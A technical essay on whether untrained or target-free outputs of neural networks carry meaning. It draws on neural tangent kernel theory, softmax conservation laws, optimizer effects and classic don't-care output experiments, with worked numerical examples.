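# Do the unconstrained parts of a trained network's output space carry meaning?

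## What is an unconstrained region of output space, and what would meaning there look like?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a list of numbers and transforms it through a series of layers into another list of numbers, the output. The output space is the set of all lists the network could produce. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs on a set of examples are from the outputs the designers want. But the loss depends on only some of the outputs, for only some inputs, and often only on some of their properties. The rest of the output space is unconstrained, meaning that no term in the loss applies to it and training affects what the network produces there only indirectly. Whether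 anything in those regions carries meaning is an open question, and the evidence comes from several literatures that rarely cite one another.

Take a small network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its layers turn a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, the activations of the last hidden layer; these are the network's features. A final set of weights, the head, turns the features into outputs. The cat score is a weighted sum of the features, $z_{cat} = w_{cat}\cdot g(x)$, and the dog score is another, $z_{dog} = w_{dog}\cdot g(x)$. Raw scores of this sort are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

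$$p_{cat} = \frac{e^{z_{cat}}}{e^{z_{cat}}+e^{z_{dog}}}$$

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct animal, so the loss falls as $p$ rises. Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, and repeatedly moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

This is supervised training, because people have supplied the labels. Unsupervised training uses no labels, and the network learns to model or reproduce the data. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a photograph into a short code and then reconstructs the photograph from it. In self-supervised training the targets come from the data, as when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. The choice of targets affects which parts of the network's computation are left unconstrained. A cat-or-dog label supplies at most one bit per photograph,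 so most of what the network computes has no target. An autoencoder has a target for every pixel it outputs, and the unconstrained part is mainly in its codes.

### Four kinds of unconstrained output

If we add a third output unit, $s = w_{spare}\cdot g(x)$, to the classifier and leave it out of the softmax and the loss, it is an untrained output. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, train a small network of this kind on MNIST handwritten digits. It has ten logits for the digits and three "no-class" logits, and the loss uses only the ten. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call such a group of spare units a ghost head. The spare unit produces a number for every photograph, and as they point out, that number shifts during training because the features it is computed from change, even though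 nothing corrects it.

Suppose instead that the designers want the spare unit to report whether the animal wears a collar, but they recorded this only for the dogs. The unit then has targets for dog photographs and none for cat photographs, which makes it a don't-care output. Bartell, Cottrell and Elman, in *The Role of Input and Target Similarity in Assimilation*, studied such units in small networks. They set the error at a don't-care output to zero, so it doesn't contribute to the weight changes for that example. Training on the dogs still moves the unit's weights away from their initial values, and the unit applies whatever rule it learned from the dogs to cat photographs. The network has also processed the cat photographs throughout training, but without a collar target.

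Part of an output's range can also lack targets. For example, no label corresponds to a cat score of −30. Training on dog photographs pushes the cat score below the dog score, but softmax depends only on the difference between them. Scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give a cat probability of 0.88, and so do scores of −30 and −32. A network can therefore give an image a strongly negative cat score and still classify it as a cat with fair confidence. Finding out whether such a score ever represents the opposite of a cat takes an experiment.

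The cat and dog units also produce scores for inputs unlike the training data, such as photographs of trucks or television static. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that, with no data beyond the training range, the outermost pieces of the network's function extend without limit, so the network keeps applying the rule that held at the edge. The data do not determine a single continuation. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) notes that infinitely many processes agree on a finite training window, to any fixed tolerance, and differ arbitrarily outside it. A sine wave and a polynomial that approximates it on that window are one example.

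A related case arises in networks that produce images from codes. An autoencoder's decoder learns to rebuild training photographs from the codes its encoder assigns to them, but the latent space, the space of possible codes, usually contains many other codes. The decoder still produces an image when given one of these, even though the code is an unfamiliar input to the decoder and an internal state of the whole autoencoder that no training photograph produced.

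"Unconstrained" comes in degrees. Add trucks to the classifier as a third class with its own logit. On a cat photograph the loss is now

$$\log\left(1 + e^{z_{dog}-z_{cat}} + e^{z_{truck}-z_{cat}}\right)$$

which falls as either wrong score sinks. The formula treats dog and truck alike. With a cat score of 5, scores of 1 for dog and 0 for truck cost exactly as much as 0 for dog and 1 for truck. So the label "cat" pushes both wrong classes down and leaves their order open. If a trained classifier nevertheless ranks dog above truck on cat photographs, the order must come from somewhere else, perhaps from features that cats and dogs have in common. The spare unit sits at the far end of this scale, with no term in the loss at all, yet even there the unit takes its input from features that training has shaped.

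### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024) proposed a more exact vocabulary for unfamiliar inputs in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. The training inputs are treated as points in space, and the definitions use weighted sums of these points, with weights that add up to one. If every weight lies between zero and one, the sums fill the convex hull, the region between the points. If weights may also be negative or larger than one, the sums fill the affine hull, the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that the points span. Interpolation means estimating a function at a new point inside the convex hull, extrapolation at a point outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and hyperpolation at a point outside both. If all the training photographs are black and white, with equal red, green and blue values in every pixel,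 a colour photograph requires hyperpolation, because no weighted sum of greys gives a colour.

Examples can suggest how a function continues into a dimension they do not span. Ord illustrates this with the curve $\cos(\sqrt{x^2+400})$, known only along a line. One could extend it into a plane by copying it unchanged in the new direction. But the curve is also a slice, twenty units off centre, through the circular ripple $\cos(\sqrt{x^2+y^2})$, which has a simpler formula. Ord conjectures that the ripple and its mirror image, which fits equally well, are the best continuations. He says the problem has no canonical solution, because infinitely many surfaces contain the curve and choosing among them requires a prior, such as a preference for simplicity. He adds that the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation. In a neural network, the architecture, initialization and training procedure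 act as the prior, so the network's output off the data is evidence about them as much as about the data.

According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), the probability that a new sample falls inside the convex hull of the existing samples goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of samples grows exponentially. The affine hull has a similar problem. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but ten thousand photographs span at most 9,999 dimensions, so by the strict definition a classifier trained on them hyperpolates on practically every new picture. Ord proposes measuring instead from the curved, lower-dimensional surface near which natural data tend to lie, though this makes the definitions looser. His distinction also applies only to inputs. The examples give no value anywhere for a spare output unit,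 so "hyperpolation" describes it by analogy at best.

### Rival answers

One view is that the unconstrained regions contain meaningful structure. To tell cats from dogs, a network has to build features that track muzzles, ears and fur, and relations among those features may carry over to outputs that nobody trained. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) offers some support. Mehta and Bonner trained image networks to sort photographs into as few as eight broad classes, which gives at most three bits of label per image. The similarities among these networks' features matched human similarity judgements better than those of networks trained on a thousand classes, and eight labels are too few to specify that much detail. However, Mehta and Bonner derived most of their classes from the features of existing trained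 networks, although hand-made semantic classes gave similar results.

On a more deflationary view, unconstrained outputs inherit their structure from the inputs. Two photographs of the same cat have similar pixels, and a continuous function will tend to give them similar outputs with or without training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in language models. Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many components that are rarely active, and had another language model describe each component and then test the description. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for models with random weights as for trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks largely preserve,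 but they leave open whether random networks instead amplify that structure or introduce it.

That alternative leads towards a third view, that the contents of unconstrained regions are by-products of initialization and optimization. The spare unit's weights are the random numbers it started with, and another random seed would have given different ones. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports a case with unfamiliar inputs, where models that all predict well at 0 and 1, the values covered by their training data, behave differently from one another in between.

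These views are compatible, as the formula for the spare output, $w_{spare}\cdot g(x)$, shows. The weights $w_{spare}$ come from the initialization, $x$ carries the structure of the photograph, and training has shaped $g$. Bartell and colleagues measured several influences on don't-care outputs, including the similarity of the inputs, the similarity of the targets, the size of the training set and how far training had gone. All had significant effects, and they interacted. An experimenter can test how much each source contributes in a given case by changing the seed, changing the labels while keeping the photographs, or running the same analysis on an untrained network.

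### Three tests of meaning, and what to compare them with

The question matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal activity, commonly by assigning meanings to directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, so moving along the direction strengthens the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In a well-known example, researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text turned towards the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a direction has meaning because training makes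 the model use it in ways that matter for prediction. On that account, we can't assume that a direction the loss doesn't constrain has a meaning, and anyone who proposes one needs a way to test it.

Decoding is the easiest test to pass. A researcher fits a linear probe, a simple weighted sum, to predict a known concept, such as whether the animal is young, from the output or the features. Lee and colleagues count a concept as linearly represented if some probe keeps the average error below a stated tolerance for a stated model, location and set of inputs. The choice of concept can decide the result. They cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes on that network distinguished black discs from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but "my" discs from "yours" with 99 percent. They also warn that a successful probe shows that information is present but doesn't show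 that the network uses it.

The baseline for comparison is an untrained network of the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In a similar machine-learning result, a probe on the language model BERT with fully random weights could still detect positive and negative sentiment to some extent in 300 sentences from film reviews, so beating chance is not enough to show meaning. The kind of randomness also matters. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the model's actual starting weights did. Components from their random models also tended to be tied to a single word or word fragment, and the scores did not reflect this difference in abstractness.

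A similarity test doesn't require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. People look at three images and pick the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) derives a network's choice from its outputs by pairing the two images whose outputs point in the most similar directions and treating the third as the odd one out. Chance agreement is one in three, and the ceiling is about 67 percent because people disagree with each other. A related method, representational similarity analysis, compares tables of pairwise dissimilarities. In classifiers trained with an ordinary softmax loss, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the logits agreed with people better than the features beneath them did. This suggests that the unconstrained part of the output may carry meaning, since nearly all of the thousand logits for a photograph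 belong to wrong classes, and the photograph's label doesn't determine their order. The logits did not have the same advantage when the layers were reused for new classification tasks.

An untrained group of outputs can pass this test cheaply. Li and colleagues observe that for a large random head with weights $W_h$, the product $W_h^\top W_h$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The inner product of two photographs' untrained outputs is then close to a multiple of the inner product of their features:

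$$h(x)\cdot h(x') = g(x)^\top W_h^\top W_h\, g(x') \approx c\; g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

A wide random head thus passes on whatever similarities the features have, so the similarities in its outputs come from the features. The right comparison is a fresh random head on the same trained features, along with an untrained network to show what training added. Mehta and Bonner found that an untrained network matched neural recordings from the first visual area of the macaque brain better than any trained network did. In higher areas, networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels matched the recordings less well than the untrained one. Data processing can also change the result. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces one reported win for an untrained network in human brain data to a normalization convention.

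The opposite test is the most demanding. A direction passes if reversing it yields what people would call the opposite concept more often than reversing a random direction of the same length does. A concept that can be decoded may still fail this test, since *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe may separate a concept's values even when no consistent direction leads from one to another. Researchers who look for a direction usually subtract the representations of paired items that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Even these directions can be unreliable. Lee and colleagues note that one set of word representations solved 75 percent of such analogies on an early test but under 30 percent on a larger one. When such a direction does work, its reversal is expected to work too, because if adding it leads from "king" to "queen", subtracting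 it leads back, and the training data cover both ends.

The informative cases have data at one end only, as with the bridge direction, which has no obvious counterpart on the other side. A probe that separates cats from all other photographs has dogs, trucks and teapots at its negative end, but these are the complement of "cat" rather than its opposite. A large push in any direction may change a model's output in a way that a willing observer could describe as an opposite, so a random direction is needed for comparison. This comparison also helps in interpreting the angles between concept directions. Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so a right angle between two concept directions is weak evidence that the network represents the concepts separately.

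## What fixes an output that the loss never touches?

Linear regression is the smallest model in which this question has an exact answer. Suppose the model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ starts with weights (0, 0.3) and trains on one input, (1, 0), with target 1. The output at that input is $w_1$, so the squared loss is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, which doesn't depend on $w_2$. Gradient descent therefore raises $w_1$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.3.

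At the input (0, 1), the trained model gives 0.3, exactly as it did before training. That value comes from the random initialization, and another seed might have given −2. At (−1, 0), which is also missing from the data, the output has moved from 0 to −1, because a linear function without an intercept satisfies $f(-x) = -f(x)$. This would happen with any target, even a random one, so the sign flip is no evidence that the model represents an opposite. The sign flip also depends on the architecture. If the model has an intercept that starts at zero, training raises $w_1$ and the intercept equally until both reach 0.5, and the output at (−1, 0) stays at 0.

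Every weight vector of the form $(1, v)$ fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point, which makes it a minimum-change solution. The same holds with more data, because each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and the weights therefore never move in a direction perpendicular to all of them. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the targets in a list $y$, and no input that is a weighted sum of the others, the final weights are

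$$w_\infty = w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}(y - Xw_0)$$

### A random head on trained features

An untrained output in a neural network, $h(x) = W_h\,g(x)$, combines the frozen part of this example with a moving part. The head $W_h$ has no gradient and keeps its initial values, while the features $g$ change. Over the whole of training, the change in the untrained output is

$$h_{\text{end}}(x) - h_0(x) = W_h\,\big(g_{\text{end}}(x) - g_0(x)\big)$$

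Suppose a network has two features and one spare output unit with random head weights (0.6, −0.8). Before training, cats and dogs both have features (0.5, 0.5), so the spare unit gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 for either animal. Training on the cat and dog labels moves the cats' features to (1, 0) and the dogs' to (0, 1). The spare unit now gives 0.6 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, so it separates the classes even though it was not trained to.

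The values come from the head. With head weights (−0.6, 0.8), the same features would give −0.6 for cats and 0.8 for dogs. With (0.7, 0.7), they would give 0.7 for both, with no separation. In general, the gap between the two classes is the dot product of the head with the difference between their features. A random head seldom makes that product exactly zero, but the product is equally likely to be positive or negative. The seed therefore determines how the feature difference learned in training appears at the spare unit.

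Li and colleagues work out how an error at the trained logits reaches the untrained output. If $W_z$ is the trained head and $\eta$ the learning rate, one small training step on the photograph $x'$ changes the untrained output at another photograph $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta h(x) \approx -\eta\; W_h\, K_g(x,x')\, W_z^\top\, \nabla_z \ell(x')$$

From right to left, $\nabla_z\ell(x')$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and $W_z^\top$ converts it into a gradient for the features. $K_g(x,x')$ describes how updating the features of $x'$ also changes those of $x$, and $W_h$ converts that change into a change in the spare output. The formula has no direct term between the heads because they share no weights. The connection through the features also allows a second network to learn the task by copying untrained outputs.

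### The kernel formula

The output of a deep network isn't linear in its weights, but a small change in the weights alters it almost linearly. With $\theta$ for all the weights and $\theta_0$ for their initial values,

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the output before training and $\nabla f_0(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects it. This is linear regression again, with $\nabla f_0(x)$ in the role of the input. The dot product $K(x,x') = \nabla f_0(x)\cdot\nabla f_0(x')$ measures how much a correction at $x'$ spills over to $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave $K$ that name and derived the function that a very wide network reaches at the end of training:

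$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big)$$

$X$ stands for the training inputs and $Y$ for their targets. The last bracket contains the network's errors on the training data before training, the inverse matrix accounts for overlap between training inputs, and $K(x,X)$ determines how the correction affects the output at $x$. In the regression example, $K(x,x')$ is $x\cdot x'$. For (0, 1) and the training input, $K$ equals 0, so the output at (0, 1) stays at 0.3. For (−1, 0) and the training input, $K$ equals −1, so the output at (−1, 0) changes by −1.

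The formula holds only if the loss is the squared error, the steps are very small, training continues until the error is gone, and $K(X,X)$ has an inverse. The hidden layers must also be infinitely wide, with each layer's weights divided by the square root of its width. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in that limit, the kernel is the same for every random seed and stays constant during training. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, though they suspect this assumption is unnecessary. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network of finite width $n$, trained with a learning rate below a certain threshold, stays within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the linear model.

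Rearranging the formula separates the contribution of the targets from that of the seed:

$$f(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y \;+\; \Big[f_0(x) - K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big]$$

The term before the bracket comes from the targets and is the same for every seed. The bracket is what remains of the initialization. It is zero at the training inputs and averages to zero over many seeds. Suppose there is one training input with target 1 and initial output 0.2, its kernel value with itself is 1, and its kernel value with a new input is 0.5. The targets then contribute 0.5 at the new input. If the initial output there was −0.4, the seed contributes −0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.5, and the trained network outputs 0. A researcher who saw only this output could easily mistake it for a neutral answer learned from the data.

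To test the predicted spread, Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, on four points of a circle and plotted the outputs around the rest of it. The mean and variance across seeds came close to the theoretical values, even at width 50. Wide networks trained on the same data still produce different outputs between the data points, and the formula predicts by how much.

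Some versions of the theory leave out the network's initial output, which depends on the random seed. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a fully trained, sufficiently wide network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is equivalent to kernel regression, assuming the network's initial output is zero. This assumption simplifies the prediction but removes the term that matters most where there are no targets.

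The kernel results also qualify the idea that initialization acts as a prior. According to Lee, Xiao and colleagues, if only the last layer of an infinitely wide network learns, the functions learned from different seeds follow exactly the distribution that Bayesian inference would give. If all layers learn, the distribution is not in general the posterior of any probabilistic model, so "prior" only loosely describes what the seed and the training procedure contribute.

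### Why wide networks leave spare outputs alone

When a network has several outputs, the kernel has an entry for every pair. An untrained output changes during training only if its entry with some trained output is nonzero. In a very wide network, these entries vanish.

The reason is the product $W_h K_g W_z^\top$. As the layers widen, $K_g(x,x')$ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of two independent random weight vectors, divided by the number of features. The average of $n$ products of independent standard normal numbers typically has size $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for a hundred features and 0.01 for ten thousand. For a trained output's effect on itself, the average is over squares, so it stays near 1.

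The spare output uses the same features as the trained outputs, but in this limit the effects of changes to those features cancel at the spare output. Each feature moves only by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, up or down according to the sign of its weight to the trained output. These small moves therefore add up at the trained output, while their effects on the spare output have random signs.

Jacot and colleagues conclude that a wide network with many outputs behaves like a set of separate networks, one for each output. Cross-entropy does link the trained logits, since every probability depends on all of them, but it doesn't link them to a unit outside the softmax. In the wide limit, that unit keeps its initial function throughout training. The cats and dogs in the worked example could not have separated at the spare unit in this limit, because that required features to move from (0.5, 0.5) to (1,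 0), and features barely move in this limit.

Real networks depart from the limit because their width is finite. Jacot and colleagues found that after 200 training steps the kernel grew noticeably in a network of width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits and found that the kernel's relative change shrank with width $n$ at a rate closer to $1/n$ than to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

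Feature learning, in which individual features change substantially, can also change a spare output, even in a wide network. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses a different scaling of weights and learning rates, called mean-field or μP, under which the features keep changing at infinite width. If each of $n$ features changes by a moderate amount and a spare unit adds them up with random weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total change doesn't vanish as $n$ grows, though it would with random weights of size $1/n$. So training can affect a spare output quite differently in two equally wide networks, depending on how their designers scaled the weights.

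### The direction that softmax leaves free

An ordinary softmax classifier already has a direction in its output space that the loss doesn't constrain. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) leaves this symmetry out of its main analysis because it involves at most one degree of freedom.

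The head has more free directions than a single list of logits does. Adding the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class shifts all the logits for photograph $x$ by the same amount, $v\cdot g(x)$, so the probabilities stay the same for every possible photograph. Since $v$ has one component per feature, a head with 512 features has 512 directions that the data do not constrain at all.

Gradient descent doesn't move the head along these directions. For class $i$, with weights $w_i$, predicted probability $p_i$ and target $y_i$ (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the gradient is

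$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,g(x)$$

The probabilities add up to one and so do the targets, so the gradients of all the classes add up to zero. Suppose the cat weights are (0.4, 0) and the dog weights are (0, 0.4), and a cat photograph has features (1, 1). Both logits are 0.4 and both probabilities are 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step changes the cat weights to (0.5, 0.1) and the dog weights to (−0.1, 0.3). Their sum stays at (0.4, 0.4).

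Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this for gradient flow, an idealization of training with infinitely small steps, as a conservation law like those that follow from symmetries in physics. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show that the sum is also conserved under the finite steps of stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a classification layer with $m$ input features has exactly $m$ independent conserved quantities of this kind: for each feature, the sum of its weights over all classes.

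The sum of all the logits is therefore

$$\sum_i z_i(x) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\cdot g(x)$$

a fixed random head applied to trained features, which is just what an untrained output is. If the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, the match is exact. Training changes the features through the differences between the classes' weights, and for normal draws these differences are statistically independent of the sum.

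In a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, whose weights add up to zero, the dog score is the negative of the cat score on every photograph. This makes the two classes opposites by arithmetic alone, and the same would be true of a classifier of cats and teapots.

### What weight decay and Adam change

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the regression example, the data don't constrain $w_2$, so it falls from 0.3 towards zero, and the output at (0, 1) falls with it. Training thus moves from a solution near the starting point to one with small weights. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) proves a version of this for linear models trained with momentum. Without weight decay, the components that the data leave undetermined settle at some finite value instead of shrinking to zero.

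Kunin and colleagues predicted the same for the summed weights of a softmax head. Whatever the data, the sum should shrink in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. They trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on the Tiny ImageNet photographs, and the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.005, which they used in one experiment, the sum halves about every 1,400 steps. With very strong momentum, the sum oscillated, as their equations predicted. So a free quantity can change sign during training because of an optimizer setting, with no change in what the network represents.

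If designers also apply weight decay to a spare head, all its weights shrink at the same rate. For example, halving the head (0.6, −0.8) changes the outputs for cats and dogs to 0.3 and −0.4. The outputs get smaller but keep the same ratio, so a correlation or a comparison of directions wouldn't reveal the decay.

A penalty on the weights can also make outputs influence each other. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte, 2021) proved this for ReLU networks that minimize the sum of the loss and a penalty on squared weights. In one example, a network has two inputs and two outputs. Output A has six training points, which agree with the function $x_2$. Output B has only four, all on one line through the origin, and many functions fit them. Trained without A's data, B becomes $(x_1 + 2x_2)/5$. Trained together with A, it becomes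 $x_2/2$. Both functions fit B's data, but at the input (1, 0), where B has no target, the first gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.

B has stopped using $x_1$ because A doesn't use it. The penalty has this effect because it applies to the outputs jointly. In terms of the function the network computes, it penalizes bends, and the penalty at each place is the length of a vector that lists how sharply every output bends there. If two outputs already bend by 100 at some place, a bend of 1 in a third adds only about 0.0035 to the length, compared with 1 where no other output bends. An output with few targets therefore tends to vary along the directions that other outputs already use. Heiss and colleagues point out that in the usual kernel limit, the corresponding penalty splits into a separate term for each output, which makes this transfer impossible.

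The same penalty has the opposite effect on an output with no targets. In the example, A becomes zero everywhere if its data are missing. These results describe networks that minimize the penalized loss perfectly, and Heiss and colleagues leave the comparison with ordinary gradient descent to later work. Still, the results suggest that partly trained outputs can inherit structure under a penalty that sets wholly untrained outputs to zero.

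Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This changes which solution counts as close to the starting weights. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and is trained on the input (1, 0.5) with target 1. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the input and ends at (0.8, 0.4). Adam removes the difference in gradient size, so it moves both weights equally and ends at about (0.67, 0.67). Both models output 1 on the training input, but on the input (0, 1) the model trained with gradient descent outputs 0.4 and the one trained with Adam outputs about 0.67.

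Adam also breaks the conservation of the summed head. Suppose the updates for three classes are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, which sum to zero. If the last class is rare and Adam doubles its update, the sum becomes −0.3. With only two classes, the gradients are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the sum is still conserved. But the weights of a spare head have no gradient for Adam to rescale, so they don't change.

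In language models the effect is large. The classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), whose frequencies differ by orders of magnitude, and each token has a vector of weights in the output layer. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained a model with 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, and the length of the average of these vectors grew to 82 percent of a typical vector's length. When they made Adam use the same rescaling for every token, the figure was 3 percent. They concluded that the shift comes from the output side of the model, and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that other observations agree.

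The shift also interferes with tests of meaning. With ordinary Adam, similarities between the token vectors correlated with human judgements of word similarity at about 0.05, compared with about 0.57 under the modified version. The modification may have improved the vectors in other ways. But a component common to all the vectors makes any two of them point in similar directions, whatever the words mean, and the loss doesn't penalize it because softmax cancels its effect.

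### Predictions for the rival answers

If unconstrained outputs are by-products of initialization and optimization, redrawing a spare unit's weights should give it unrelated values, and those values should average to zero over many seeds. The theory predicts both for any single untrained output. For a wide network with standard scaling, it also predicts that training barely changes the unit's output on each photograph. For an output with some targets, only the bracketed part of the kernel formula should average to zero.

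Theory also supports the view that the structure comes from the inputs, because the outputs are already structured before training. Jacot and colleagues show that each output of a wide untrained network is a random function whose values at two inputs are correlated, with a strength that depends on the inputs and the architecture. Individual values will therefore differ from seed to seed, but a table of pairwise similarities between inputs, computed over many spare units, should hardly differ. If the table for a trained network looks the same, training has added nothing to it.

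According to the theory, a wholly untrained output can acquire learned meaning only through changes in the features. If this happens, the similarities should differ from those in the untrained network and follow the labels, so training on the same photographs sorted by another criterion would produce a different table of similarities. The effect should weaken as the network widens under standard scaling, but it can persist under feature-learning scaling.

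A spare unit is less likely to pass the opposite test. A random head and its negative are equally likely at initialization and have the same loss, so training cannot make the positive end of the unit stand for a concept and the negative end for its opposite. A random head could preserve the opposition only if the features already placed the two concepts on opposite sides of some midpoint, and the seed would then determine which concept got the higher value.

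## Do outputs left without targets follow the inputs or the targets?

Unlike a spare unit, a don't-care output has targets for some inputs, so training changes its weights. On an input where it has no target, it might take the same value as it does for inputs that look similar, or the same value as it does for inputs where the network's other outputs have similar targets. Bartell and colleagues described and tested both ideas, which come from early network models of speech.

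Michael Jordan (1986), in *Serial Order*, trained a network to produce a word one phoneme, or speech sound, at a time. Each phoneme was a list of features, and Jordan gave some features no target. In "freon", for example, nasality is low for the *f* and high for the *n*, but might have no target for the sounds between them. After training, nasality could take intermediate values on those sounds and so start to rise before the *n*. Human speakers also let neighbouring sounds overlap. Bartell and colleagues use "assimilation" to describe how a don't-care output, one without a target, takes on a value through training.

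Jordan attributed the effect to the similarity of the inputs. Part of the network's input is a state, which is a fading record of its past outputs. Each state is the previous state multiplied by a decay factor, plus the previous output. States that are close in time therefore tend to be similar, and a continuous function gives similar outputs for similar inputs unless training separates the outputs.

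Mary Hare (1990), in *The Role of Similarity in Hungarian Vowel Harmony*, applied the same kind of network to a case where a vowel does not always match the nearest one. A Hungarian suffix vowel normally matches the last vowel of the word in backness (how far back the tongue is). But in "taxinak", the suffix has the back vowel *a*, which matches the *a* of "taxi" and skips the *i*. Hare's network got both the regular and the exceptional cases right without a rule for skipping certain vowels. In her explanation, two vowels with many target features in common can share a value on the don't-care output even if their inputs are less alike, because the similar targets would push their hidden representations close together.

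Bartell and colleagues give a counter-example to each explanation. In one, which they credit to Hare, a network with seven outputs produces a sequence of three steps, and the first output has no target at step 3. The state at step 3 is closer to the state at step 2 (a distance of about 1.3) than to the state at step 1 (about 1.6). The first output's target was 1 at step 1 and 0 at step 2, so if it followed input similarity, it would be 0 at step 3. Its average over 50 networks was 0.9. The other six targets are the same at step 3 as at step 1, as Hare's explanation requires.

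Her explanation fails in the other example. All seven numbers in the state are 0.5 at step 1, 0.3 at step 2 and 1.2 at step 3. The targets are all 0 at step 1 and all 1 at steps 2 and 3, except that the first output again has no target at step 3. Based on target similarity, that output should be 1 at step 3, but it averaged 0.0 across 25 networks. The layout of the inputs may explain this. As the state rises from 0.3 through 0.5 to 1.2, the other six outputs have to go from 1 to 0 and back to 1. The first output has targets only at 0.3 and 0.5, so it can fit both by falling once and staying low.

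### Varying the two similarities independently

Hare's simulations could not separate the two explanations, because changing an early target also changed every later state. Bartell and colleagues therefore replaced the sequences with random binary patterns. Their networks had 10 inputs, 4 hidden units and 11 outputs. One training pattern had targets for the first ten outputs but none for the eleventh. For the eleventh output, a second pattern, the key, had a target of 1, and the remaining patterns, the neutral ones, had a target of 0. If the eleventh output was close to 1 on the incomplete pattern, it had assimilated to the key.

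The experimenters set the similarity between the key and the incomplete pattern to low, neutral or high, separately for the inputs and for the ten known targets. In one example, the two patterns shared nine of ten input bits but only one of ten target bits. The experimenters also varied the number of training patterns (4, 8 or 12) and the error at which training stopped (eleven levels from 2.0 to 0.0002), which made 297 conditions with 50 attempts in each. Some networks never reached the required error, and so many failed with 12 patterns that the statistical analysis covers only the conditions with 4 or 8.

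The F statistic, which compares variation between conditions with variation among networks in the same condition, was 293.9 for target similarity, 99.9 for input similarity, 58.0 for the stopping error and 52.0 for the number of patterns. These figures depend on the range of conditions the experimenters chose, so they don't show that targets matter three times as much as inputs in general. The second-largest value, 197.2, was for the interaction between target similarity and stopping error, so the effect of target similarity depended heavily on how long the network had trained.

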